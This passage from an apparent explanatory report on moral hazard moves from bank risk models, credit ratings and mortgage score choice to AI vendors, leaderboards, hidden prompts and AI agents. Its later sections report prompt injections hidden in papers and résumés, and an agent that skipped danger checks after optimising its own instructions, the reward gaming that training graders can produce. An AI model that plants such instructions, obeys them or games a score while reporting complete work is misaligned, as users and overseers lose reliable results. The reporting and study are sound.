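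The bias came from new loans. For model-based loans made in the 12 months after the reform, forecasts underestimated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and 1 point more in 2010, than for those made in the 12 months before it. Loans under the fixed rule showed no such change. Banks do not seem to have altered forecasts for existing loans, which did not change significantly when a loan moved from the fixed rule to the model-based one. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks became less inclined to record unfavorable soft information, such as doubts about a company's management, once it raised their capital requirement. The judgments that officers entered could therefore become more favorable without any change to the approved formula.

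### Innocent explanations for the low forecasts

A bank's forecasts of default risk can be too low even if it doesn't deliberately lower them. Suppose that ten banks assess a company honestly and the most optimistic one offers the best terms. That bank makes the loan, and only its forecast enters the data. Behn and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they found that banks charged the same company higher interest in the same year when the loan was model-based, which is odd if the banks thought those loans were safer. This evidence is weaker than the rest because it covers fewer than 12,000 loan records and interest rates can differ for reasons other than default risk.

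The objection about the order in which supervisors approved the models is weaker. They approved the best-tested models first, so the forecasts from approved models should have been more accurate than the others.

The supervisors could easily have missed the bias because they checked hundreds of models one at a time and did not see the interest rates that banks charged. Behn and colleagues say they are not alleging fraud.

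### Several banks rating one borrower

American data allow a closer comparison, because several banks often share one large loan. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loan. The 2014 draft, which covers 15 very large banks and 7,569 borrowers from 2010 to 2013, compares each bank's risk forecast with the median among the banks sharing the loan. The forecasts of low-capital and high-capital banks differed by as much as 1 percentage point, enough to change the capital requirement on a typical loan by about a third.

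A bank's forecasts also tended to be lower when its own capital was lower, so the relationship probably does not arise only because some banks are more optimistic and therefore hold less capital. It was strongest for privately held borrowers, about whom outsiders know little and a bank has more room for judgment. Low-capital banks' forecasts also tracked loan interest rates less closely, which suggests that these banks left some of what they knew out of their forecasts.

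The draft compares the banks' forecasts with one another, not with later defaults, so it cannot show which banks were right. Some of the banks were also in a trial period in which their forecasts did not yet affect their capital.

The two studies disagree about where the bias was largest. Behn and colleagues found it among the safest borrowers and argue that a small cut to a low forecast saves the most capital. Plosser and Santos found it among riskier borrowers and argue from the same formula that a bank must cut a high forecast further to save a given amount. The disagreement may partly depend on whether the gap between forecast and actual defaults is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. A forecast of 0.06 percent for companies that default at a rate of 0.53 percent is too low by a factor of nine but by less than half a percentage point. Even so, the formula is weak support for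 either result because it can be used to explain both. The finding that banks short of capital report lower risk is more reliable, because it appears in two countries and does not depend on how the gap is measured.

### Limits on what the models can save

In 2017 regulators agreed on changes to the international rules. According to Behn and colleagues, these set a higher minimum for default forecasts, restrict how banks may estimate them and introduce an output floor, which limits how far a bank's models can reduce its total requirement below the standard one. That year the European Central Bank began a review of banks' models that involved more than 200 on-site examinations.

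The full output floor is 72.5 percent of the standard requirement. The floor took effect in the European Union in January 2025. It is 55 percent there in 2026 and is due to reach the full level in 2030.

For a bank that made only loans like those in the safest German group, the standard requirement would be €8 per €100 and the full floor would be

0.725 × €8 = €5.80.

That is three times the €1.90 its own model would allow and close to the €6.10 that actual defaults implied. At the 2026 level the floor would be €4.40. But the floor applies to the bank's total, so the requirement on one group of loans can stay low if the requirements on others are high enough. In the German data the average risk weight, the percentage of a loan that counts towards the capital requirement, was 49 percent for model-based loans, about 80 percent of the 61.6 percent average for the others. The full floor would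 therefore prevent extreme savings but might not affect a typical one.

Regulators could also supply the models themselves. Behn and colleagues doubt that this would solve the problem, because banks would change their behavior in response to an official model too.

### Credit ratings for pooled debt

Investors who buy pooled debt often rely on a credit rating agency to judge it, and the issuer pays the agency. Before the financial crisis, many of these ratings were for collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO buys bonds, loans or other debts and sells claims on them in layers called tranches. The top tranche is paid first and loses money only after the tranches below it have lost everything. Investors accept a lower return on the top tranche if it is rated AAA, the highest rating, so the issuer wants the AAA tranche to be as large as possible.

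A rating agency's model estimates how large the AAA tranche of a collateralized debt obligation (CDO) can safely be. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency frequently approved a larger AAA tranche than its main model supported. Their 2009 draft puts the average addition at 12.1 percent of the CDO. The agency adjusted the tranche size upward in 84 percent of cases.

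An analyst may have good reasons to depart from a model, such as an unusually experienced CDO manager or an insurer's promise to cover some losses. But Griffin and Tang found that such features did not explain the analysts' adjustments, and that the model's own output explained them much better.

| | AAA share under the model (%) | Adjustment (points) | Actual AAA share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA share under the model | 42.6 | +26.8 | 69.4 |
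| Fifth with the largest | 85.3 | About 0 | 85.3 |

The agency made larger favorable adjustments to CDOs that looked weaker under the model, and CDOs with larger adjustments were downgraded more often later. Their initial weakness may explain some of the downgrades, but in that case the model had assessed their risk correctly and the adjustments concealed it. The risk manager in Berg's study, who improved on a model's decisions, earned a fixed salary, whereas the agency's analysts worked for a company whose income depended on the issuers they were judging.

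The agency had also relaxed the standard for its model's results. According to the 2009 draft, only 1.4 percent of the AAA tranches issued before April 2007 met the agency's own default-rate standard for AAA, and more than nine in ten met only the standard for AA, the next grade down. From about April 2007, most new CDOs complied exactly with the AAA standard. Griffin and Tang estimate that, without the adjustments and the looser standard, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average, several grades lower.

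Issuers could run the rating software for free before asking for a rating, much as the officers at the European bank could run scoring trials, and could change the size of the tranches until the result was acceptable. If they still disagreed with the agency, they could pay a small fee and go to a competitor. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that agencies made upward adjustments when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one, although investors had paid extra for the second rating. This fits better with agencies relaxing their judgments to match each other than with issuers merely picking the more lenient agency, since in that case tranches that satisfied both agencies should have been safer.

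These statistical patterns leave room for doubt about motives, but the agencies' settlements with the US Department of Justice and a group of states leave less. In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion and signed a statement of facts acknowledging that it had decided when to test and introduce updates to its CDO model based partly on how an update would affect its business with issuers. In January 2017 Moody's agreed to pay nearly $864 million and acknowledged that it had rated some securities by a more lenient standard than the one it had published and had not told the public. Neither company admitted breaking the law, but a signed statement of facts is better evidence than the unproven allegations in the Kabbage settlement.

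The S&P statement also shows that a company can bias its ratings by delaying a model update. If the new version would produce lower ratings, the delay preserves the higher ones without anyone entering a false number or overriding a result.

### Two credit scores for one mortgage

American mortgage lenders recently gained a choice between two credit scoring models, and they can profit from that choice even if neither model is biased. For decades Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accepted only the classic FICO score. In July 2025 their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), announced that they would also accept VantageScore 4.0. FHFA argued that competition would help consumers and lenders, and that newer models predict defaults better. After a limited rollout, Fannie Mae opened the choice to all its lenders on September 9, 2026 (*VantageScore® 4.0 Broad Lender Availability*, 2026).

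A lender can now choose a score separately for each loan. If a loan has several borrowers, the lender must use the same model for all of them, and it must obtain a VantageScore from each of the three national credit bureaus. Fannie Mae's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative* adds that lenders may use either score for manually underwritten loans, which the September rules had not allowed.

*FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026) reports that selected lenders should start using a third score, from the newer FICO 10T model, in December 2027. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages for the government, will accept both newer models from January 2027.

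The choice matters because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge more for loans to borrowers with lower scores. By late September they had unified their pricing for the two models, according to *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore* (Sinnock, 2026). A lender that sees both scores can therefore use the higher one, offer the borrower a better rate than a competitor would, and sell the loan along with its default risk.

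### Why the higher of two honest scores is too high

Suppose a borrower deserves a score of 700, and two honest models each estimate it with independent errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 20 points. The higher score equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. Over many borrowers, the average of the two is right, so the higher score is too high by half the average gap.

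The gap between two such errors has a standard deviation of √2 × 20, or about 28 points. If the errors follow the normal bell curve, the average size of the gap is 0.8 times that, or about 22.6 points. Half of it is

0.5 × 22.6 ≈ 11.

A lender that always reports the higher of two models' scores raises the reported score by about 11 points on average, even though neither model is biased. With three independent scores, the gain would be about 17 points. The same thing happens when a company tests an AI system several times and publishes only the best result.

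Real scores rely on mostly the same credit records, so their errors should be partly correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, the gain from choosing between two scores would fall to 8 points. Errors larger than 20 points would increase that gain.

In *"Lender choice" introduces a bias to default rates for mortgage underwriting*, Glowacki, Huff and Ludden (2025) of Milliman, an actuarial consulting firm, measured the effect on about 45 million mortgages for which both classic FICO and VantageScore were available. Classic FICO averaged 755, VantageScore averaged 765, and the higher of the two averaged 775. The higher score was on average 15 points above the midpoint of the two, so a borrower's two scores differed by an average of 30 points.

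The next table gives the percentage of loans that ever fell 90 days behind for each score the researchers used to sort the borrowers.

| Score band | Classic FICO | VantageScore 4.0 | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640–659 | 11.3 | 10.8 | 14.7 |
| 680–699 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 9.5 |
| 720–739 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| 760–779 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 780–850 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The band from 680 to 699 shows how this happens. Under classic FICO it held about 3 million loans. When the researchers used the higher of the two scores, 1.8 million of those loans moved to better bands, and only 5.5 percent of them defaulted. The other 1.2 million stayed because VantageScore had not rated them higher, and 9.6 percent of them defaulted. About 600,000 loans moved in from lower bands, with a default rate of 9.3 percent. Across all bands, default rates were about 30 percent higher than under classic FICO.

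Sorting the loans differently doesn't change how many default. The cost to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac comes from charging too little for the loans. Glowacki and colleagues cite an American Enterprise Institute estimate that the two companies' fee income would fall by 10 to 13 percent. The companies would probably raise their prices to make up for it, and investors would want compensation for the added uncertainty. Milliman's *The impact of "lender choice" on mortgage pricing* (2026) estimates that mortgage rates could rise by at least 0.125 percentage points even before any increase in fees. On a typical $375,000 loan, that is about $363 a year. Some borrowers would pay this and gain nothing from the choice of score, because both their scores put them in the same price band.

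### What FICO and VantageScore say

FICO had the market to itself before the change and stands to lose from the new policy. FICO's *Statement on FHFA's Interim Lender Choice Policy* warns of gaming and says that lenders who keep no risk will choose a less rigorous score while taxpayers back the loans. It notes that lenders mostly choose FICO for car loans and credit cards, where they bear the losses. It also objects that the three credit bureaus own VantageScore and control the price and distribution of both scores.

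VantageScore earns more if lenders switch to its scores. Its *Mortgage Credit Score Competition vs. the Myth of "Credit Score Gaming"* (2026) replies that FICO used its monopoly to raise prices by more than 1,000 percent, and that Congress passed a law in 2018 to bring in competition. It adds that a higher score from a different model does not make a borrower more likely to default. It argues that the two scales should be compared by finding which scores correspond to the same default risk.

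The average risk of the loans that lenders report at 690 changes, even though, as VantageScore says, the borrower's risk does not. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac base their prices on that average. Matching the two scales would remove the 10-point difference between the averages but not the bias from choosing between the scores, which appeared in the worked example even though the two models were perfectly matched. Glowacki and colleagues repeated their analysis with equivalent score ranges that VantageScore had proposed and reached the same conclusion.

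FICO's argument also has a gap. It proposes introducing FICO 10T as soon as possible, but a third score would give lenders more options if they could still choose a score for each loan. That choice causes the bias, not VantageScore in particular. A lender that had to commit to one score for all its loans for a year would have much less opportunity to select favorable scores.

FICO has also paid for some of Milliman's work. The October 2025 paper on lender choice names no sponsor, but FICO commissioned a later comparison of FICO 10T and VantageScore by Glowacki, who worked on both. VantageScore demanded in *Milliman Misleads* (2026) that Milliman withdraw an earlier version of that comparison, partly because it used a score from only one bureau when lenders must obtain three. This criticism does not apply to the lender-choice paper, which used the middle of the three scores and public data.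 Glowacki, Huff and Nunez Magana (2026) say in *Evaluating lender choice in mortgage credit risk* that other researchers in the industry have reproduced the lender-choice paper's main result.

The paper assumes that every lender sees both scores and always uses the higher, so its figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. All the loans in its data had also passed under classic FICO, which leaves out any borrowers whom only VantageScore would admit. Fannie Mae reports that 37 percent of conventional applications in its software in September 2026 included a VantageScore. But VantageScore said that just over 9 percent of the mortgages the two companies securitized between May and August had relied on its score alone, according to National Mortgage Professional's *FHFA Opens VantageScore To All GSE Lenders, Eyes Credit Report Overhaul*.

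Some lenders compare borrowers' FICO scores and VantageScores. The publication Once quotes an executive at United Wholesale Mortgage, a large lender, as saying the company had seen perhaps thousands of borrowers with a FICO score of, say, 642 and a VantageScore of 708, and that the difference saved them thousands of dollars. The higher score may be more accurate for some of these borrowers. A loan originator told the same publication that borrowers with long credit histories, like her, tend to score lower on VantageScore. Lenders can keep using FICO for those borrowers.

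### Telling a shaded model from an unlucky one

A back-test should reveal a model that is too optimistic, but bad luck can produce the same result. Suppose a bank forecasts a default rate of 0.38 percent when the true rate is 0.5 percent. On 1,000 loans it expects about four defaults and will typically see five, a difference too small to show that the forecast is wrong. On 10,000 loans it expects 38 and will typically see 50. Chance alone moves such a count by about six in either direction, so 12 extra defaults suggest, but do not prove, that the model is too optimistic.

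Even that calculation assumes that companies default independently, but a recession makes many default at once. Among the German model-based loans, the yearly default rate ranged from 2.1 to 3.0 percent. One bad year can therefore raise defaults by more than the shading in this example does.

A comparison group is a better test of whether bad luck explains low forecasts than a larger sample of loans from the same year. A recession hurts borrowers whether or not the bank gains from a low forecast, so bad luck should affect both kinds of loan at the same bank. In Germany, only the forecasts that saved capital were too low. Bad luck is also an unlikely explanation for errors that were larger at banks short of capital, or for an agency making its largest adjustments where its model gave the issuer least.

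Without a comparison group, a persistent shortfall in predicted defaults could have causes other than deliberate shading. Even without such shading, models for securitized mortgages underpredicted defaults for years because lenders had changed how they screened borrowers. Very safe borrowers may default too rarely to test the forecasts, and in the German data the forecasts for those borrowers saved the most capital.

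The choice of test also matters, because many tests measure only whether a model ranks risky borrowers above safe ones. A bank could halve every forecast without changing the ranking, so its model would score just as well. The approved German models ranked borrowers somewhat better than the models still awaiting approval did, but their forecasts were too low.

Back-testing each credit score separately would not reveal the problem with lender choice, because the bias arises only when a lender picks between them. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could test the scores that lenders submitted, but they would need to wait several years for enough defaults. They could get an answer much sooner by obtaining the unused score for a random sample of loans. If lenders were choosing for reasons unrelated to the borrower, the submitted score would be higher than the unused one only about as often as the difference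 between the two scales predicts.

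## Evidence from AI vendors, AI deployers and AI agents

A company that rents a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, may not know which model it is getting, whereas a mortgage lender that picks the higher of two credit scores knows which model produced it. The company sends requests to the vendor over the internet and pays by the token, a word or part of a word. The vendor runs the model on its own computers, so the company sees only the answers and the bill.

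A vendor can profit by using a cheaper model without telling customers. If customers pay $10 per million tokens for a model that costs $6 to run, the vendor earns $4. With a weaker model that costs $2, it earns $8. Diverting one request in ten to the weaker model raises the vendor's profit by 10 percent, while the other nine still go to the model the customer ordered. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) adds that payment per token also rewards wordy answers and needless reasoning on easy problems.

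### Audits of the model behind the name

Models are easiest to audit when their builders publish them, because researchers can run the original and compare its answers with the vendor's. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) made this comparison for four of Meta's Llama models and found that, in summer 2024, 11 of the 31 services tested gave answers that differed statistically from the original models' answers. Those vendors may have swapped the model, compressed it to save memory, retrained it or added a watermark. Compression saves the vendor money at some risk to quality, and customers may not have known if a vendor used it.

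*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines unofficial resellers, which offer models from companies such as OpenAI and Google at a discount or in countries where those companies don't sell them. The researchers tested eight models at each of three popular resellers, 24 services in all. Their identity test compared a service's answers to set questions with those of known models, and eleven services failed it.

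| Model the customer ordered | Model the answers resembled | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open model | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B, a small open model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which skips the long reasoning | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An earlier DeepSeek version | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o, a larger model | 1 |
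| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, a larger model | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model | 2 |

When researchers tried the test on services whose models they knew, it wrongly failed 3 percent of the honest ones. At that rate, 24 honest services would produce about one failure, so chance cannot explain the 11 failures. But in four of them, the reseller appeared to supply a larger or newer model than the customer ordered, which would not normally save the reseller money. Careless routing or confusion between similar models would explain those four better than moral hazard does.

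The worst performance also didn't occur where the identity tests failed. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 percent through Google's own service and about 37 percent through the resellers, yet the identity test recognised the model at all three. Either the test missed a model swap or something else had damaged the service. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to know what the resellers intended.

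These resellers have little to lose if a customer catches them. Zhang and colleagues identified 17 such services. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of them, and four of the 17 had already closed. Researchers had used the services in 187 academic papers, so readers who trust results attributed to the wrong model may bear some of the loss.

A vendor that sends only a few requests to a different model is much harder to catch. Honest vendors run the same model with different settings, and an auditor has to tolerate those differences. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study by TokenRhythm Technologies, found that two older tests, once adjusted to tolerate them, never detected a vendor that substituted another model on 10 percent of requests. Its own test sends 200 requests, costs less than 16 cents in fees, and looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write.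 It detected 10 percent substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 simulated cases, and wrongly flagged honest services at most 7 percent of the time. When the substitute was the previous version of the same model, running on its developer's own platform with ordinary settings, the test detected nothing.

The test also needs a copy of the advertised model, so it can't check models that their builders keep private. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a 2025 paper on auditing model substitution, warns that a dishonest vendor might recognise an auditor's questions and use the real model only for those. Questions that look like ordinary traffic therefore make a better audit than a well-known benchmark.

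Vendors can also charge more by serving the right model but making its answers longer. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 commercial services by asking for longer answers. A service that already pads its output has less room to lengthen it further. Seven of the 15 showed this sign of padding. In trials, the test had wrongly flagged fewer than 2 percent of honest services. The researchers count as padding any undisclosed change that lengthens answers, even one meant to improve them, so the result is stronger evidence of hidden padding than of an intention to overcharge.

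### Why it is hard to pay for a better answer

A vendor that charges per token can inflate a bill without changing the answer, because the same sentence can be split into tokens in several ways and the customer usually can't check which split the vendor used. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) recommends charging per character, which anyone can count. That would remove the reason to misreport tokens, but a vendor could still profit by padding answers or substituting a cheaper model.

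Another remedy is to pay for results, as in the contracts for classifiers that Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld designed. Yet a customer of an AI service can usually leave at any time, and Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, show that this can defeat the purpose. In a benchmark they cite, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on 61 percent of tasks and the cheaper Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 50 percent, but Opus cost about 3.4 times as much. Imagine a customer who pays a fixed sum for a solution and leaves as soon as one works. If an attempt costs $1 with Sonnet and $3.36 with Opus, the vendor's average cost of reaching a solution is

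$1 / 0.50 = $2.00 with Sonnet, and $3.36 / 0.61 = $5.51 with Opus.

The vendor receives one payment either way, so raising it does not make Opus more attractive. A contract that pays only if every task succeeds also gives the vendor no reason to use the expensive model, because a customer who leaves at the first failure never pays.

Velasevic and colleagues propose a payment that depends on how much better the results so far fit the promised model than the cheap one, whenever the customer stops. On the benchmark's figures, each success multiplies the evidence for Opus by 0.61/0.50, or 1.22, and each failure by 0.39/0.50, or 0.78. Seven successes in ten tasks give

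1.22⁷ × 0.78³ ≈ 1.9,

so the record is only about twice as likely with Opus as with Sonnet. The more alike the models are, the more money the customer has to put at stake to make honesty pay.

Sreenivas and Larson consider giving the vendor a share of the value it creates. In a simplified version, a correct answer is worth $1 to the customer, the cheap model is right 60 percent of the time at a cost of 5 cents, and the better one is right 80 percent of the time at 15 cents. The better model adds 20 cents of value on average but costs the vendor 10 cents more, so the vendor uses it only if its share is at least half. The customer then keeps 40 cents on average. If the customer instead offers just enough to cover the cheap model's cost, it keeps 55 cents. A well-informed customer may therefore settle for the cheap model even though the better one would create more total value.

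Checking the work can also cost as much as it saves. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, give an example in which good work is worth 2 and costs the vendor 1, but the customer can only recognise it through an inspection that costs another 1, which leaves the customer with nothing. They suggest starting with a rough, cheap check and paying for a thorough one only when the first result makes it worthwhile.

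### Choosing the best of many entries

AI developers also compete on public rankings. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the votes determine each model's score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let companies test many versions privately and publish only one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

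The higher of two honest credit scores is too high on average, and the best of several Arena scores has the same bias. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four rival models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error for the identical copies, about 20 points either way, overlapped. If these are the usual 95 percent margins, chance alone would separate two identical models by about 11 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But picking the highest score from many models favors lucky scores. With the same margins, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high.

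The size of the gain in practice is less certain. Singh and colleagues' simulation gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena's *Feedback on Figure 7* objects that these numbers depend on how much the simulated models differ, which the researchers chose. Arena estimates about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and says that the bias disappears as new votes come in after release. Arena has the better argument about the size of the bias from luck, provided that new votes eventually outweigh the old ones.

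Arena adds that helping a company find its best model is part of a ranking's job. That is reasonable if the version that wins votes is also the one people will use. In April 2025, Meta's entry was a different version of Llama 4 from the one it had released for download. The site said Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The software developer Simon Willison criticised the site's reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion* for ignoring the incentive to submit dozens of models and hide all but the best.

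Both sides have commercial interests. Many of the study's researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the ranking. Arena's customers for paid evaluations include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to The Information's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. Companies whose models Arena ranks therefore also pay it, as issuers pay credit rating agencies. In *New Product*, Arena promises to evaluate all released models by the same method regardless of commercial interests.

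Arena's policy in force since April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several versions of a model and learn the results in private. Arena now marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that wants an early public score must also confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. These rules address both lucky scores and the release of a different model from the one tested, but the public still can't see how many versions a company discarded.

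### Instructions hidden from human readers

The people who supply a model's data can influence it in a new way, because a language model may treat text in a document as an instruction. In July 2025, *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 papers on the preprint site arXiv containing instructions to AI reviewers that human readers would not normally notice. The count came from searches for telltale phrases, so it doesn't show how common the practice was.

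Some people defended such instructions as traps for reviewers who improperly used AI. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts* rejects this defense because the instructions consistently served the interests of the people who wrote them. Someone setting a trap could ask for an odd but harmless phrase and would not need to ask for praise.

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) searched 196,682 résumés for prompt injections and flagged 2,030, or about 1 percent. In validation, about 86 percent of the detector's hits were correct, which would leave roughly 1,750 real cases, but the study treats 1 percent as a lower bound. *ResumeShield* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that the share had risen over time. It also cites experiments in which hidden self-promotion helped while few applicants used it and stopped helping once it became widespread, as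 one would expect when applicants compete for a fixed number of places.

Hidden text is plainly improper once someone finds it, but authors can also sway AI reviewers without saying anything false. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a study in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. The job applicants similarly described themselves as more analytical when they expected an AI to assess them.

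The *Peer-review Ethics* of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) forbids hidden instructions in papers, and the conference's 2026 review rules allow organisers to reject every paper by an author who uses them. ICML's largest known punishment, however, was of reviewers who broke its rules on using AI. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of submissions, because they belonged to 398 such reviewers.

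The organisers caught the reviewers by planting hidden instructions in every submitted paper, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences’ use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*. One critic called this a "poor mechanism" that puts too much blame on reviewers. Nihar Shah, who led the effort, called it "viable and feasible". The reviewers' conduct is a clear case of moral hazard, because they saved themselves work while authors bore the risk of an unfair decision, and it would have been hard to detect without the hidden instructions.

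### An insurer's predicted lengths of stay

A deployer can also use a model to put pressure on its own staff. In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued the American insurer UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. The case, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long an older patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth covers many such patients through Medicare Advantage, under which the government pays private insurers a largely fixed amount per member. A shorter nursing home stay therefore saves the insurer money, but the patient is harmed if the stay ends too soon.

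The families allege that UnitedHealth used the predictions to override doctors, and that it disciplined employees who deviated from them. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep stays within 1 percent of the prediction, which is less than five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days. If the allegation is true, the prediction worked as a cut-off, and employees had a reason to overlook soft information such as a patient's slow recovery. This would be the reverse of the situation at the Chinese lender, where officers could overrule the AI system but felt pressure to approve loans.

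UnitedHealth denies that the program, nH Predict, makes coverage decisions. It says the program is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. The families say that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed their denials, and that more than 90 percent of the appealed denials were overturned. The patients who appealed probably had unusually strong cases, so the 90 percent figure is not an error rate for the program. The low appeal rate suggests that a wrongful denial would rarely have cost the insurer anything.

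In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them, but it let the families continue to sue for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true. Internal records of how managers treated employees who departed from the program's predictions would be better evidence than the program's accuracy, because a prediction that is accurate on average can still be wrong for a particular patient.

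### How AI agents respond to costs and rewards

An AI agent can skip a check and then report that the work is complete. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether agents neglect work that mainly benefits others. In one experiment, an agent could answer its own question for 0.35 points, or give up those points, plus a fee, to uncover a danger facing another agent. Uncovering the danger earned the team 1 point, and the first agent received a set share of it. With a fee of 0.10, the agent gained from helping only if its share exceeded 45 percent (0.35 + 0.10), although the team gained a net 0.55 points whatever the share.

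OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed its own payoff closely, never helping when it would lose 0.05 points overall and always helping when it would gain 0.05. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 helped in 98 percent of the cases where it stood to lose points, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46 percent. All three models interpreted the payoffs correctly, so arithmetic errors don't explain the difference. But how often Fable helped at a loss depended on the setting. In a fuller version of the game, in which the other agent was also a model, it bought the information only 6 percent of the time when the fee was 0.15 and never when it was 0.40.

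Rewarding the team's result did not reliably make the agents careful either. When Malenfant had Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 revise its own instructions to raise the score, team success rose from 22 to 100 percent, but the share of cases in which the model paid to check for danger fell from 51 percent to almost zero. The model had learned to avoid the most attractive option without checking, because that option had always been the dangerous one. When Malenfant changed that pattern, success fell to 12.5 percent and then to zero. A customer who judged the agents by their original score would have had no warning of this drop.

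A score can mislead in the same way during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes higher-scoring behavior more likely. The model may learn to do what scores well instead of what serves the user, and the two look identical whenever the behavior that serves the user also scores well.

### Whether a model can have moral hazard

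Part of the definition of moral hazard clearly fits these agents. When an agent skips a check, someone else bears the loss and may not see what the agent did. It is harder to say that the agent skips the check because someone else bears the loss. A loan officer inflates an applicant's income because he wants the commission and the bank will pay for the default. The points in Malenfant's game can't be spent, and a training score is a signal that alters the model, not pay that it receives.

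Economists could reply that their theory predicts behavior and doesn't depend on what anyone feels. GPT-5.6 Sol changed its conduct almost exactly where moral hazard theory predicted it would. That prediction is useful to a deployer deciding how to divide credit among such agents, whether or not the agents want anything.

The theory fits the two Claude models less well. In the simpler experiment, Fable usually helped even though doing so reduced its own payoff, and Opus did so nearly half the time. In the earlier inspection calculation, a broker stops lying once he expects to lose by it. An agent whose choices don't follow its own payoff may not respond the same way to a higher chance of detection, so a deployer can't assume that the remedies for dishonest brokers will work on it.

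The older meaning of moral hazard applies more easily to the companies that build and deploy models. Grading a model carefully during training costs the builder money, while users bear much of the loss if the model learns to satisfy a careless grader. The builder is in a similar position to the provider who saves money on a classifier's training data, and so is a deployer that rewards its agents for finished tasks but rarely checks their work. Checks can be skipped without anyone at either company wanting that, just as participants in the die-roll experiment could choose "maximize profit" without ordering a lie.

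On this view, the model passes on an incentive that people set, but fixing those people's incentives might not be enough. A bank that keeps its loans can usually reduce false entries by checking more documents. A builder that paid for every error its model made would have a strong reason to write a better grader, but might not know how to write one that catches every shortcut.

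## Studies of remedies: retained losses, inspection, independent auditors and harder-to-game scores

After the mortgage crisis, the US Congress tried to reduce moral hazard in securitization by making the companies that assemble pools of loans and sell claims on them bear some of the losses. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 generally requires these companies, called sponsors, to keep at least 5 percent of the credit risk and bars them from hedging it. The rule took effect for home loans in December 2015 and for other loans a year later.

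### Keeping 5 percent of the risk

The sponsor can choose which 5 percent to keep. A vertical slice is 5 percent of every claim on the pool, while a horizontal slice absorbs the pool's first losses, and the two create very different incentives. In the earlier example of 100 applicants with the same score, checking them all costs $40,000 and prevents $80,000 in losses. A lender that keeps a vertical slice bears 5 percent of each loss, so checking saves it only $4,000 and it won't check them.

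Suppose instead that the lender keeps the first-loss slice of a pool of 100 loans of $100,000 each, and that this slice can absorb roughly $500,000. If nobody checks the applicants, 10 defaults cost $100,000 in total, and the lender pays all of it. The lender now keeps the full $80,000 that checking saves, which is more than checking costs. The incentive to check weakens in a crash severe enough to use up the slice whether or not the lender checks, because investors bear any losses beyond it.

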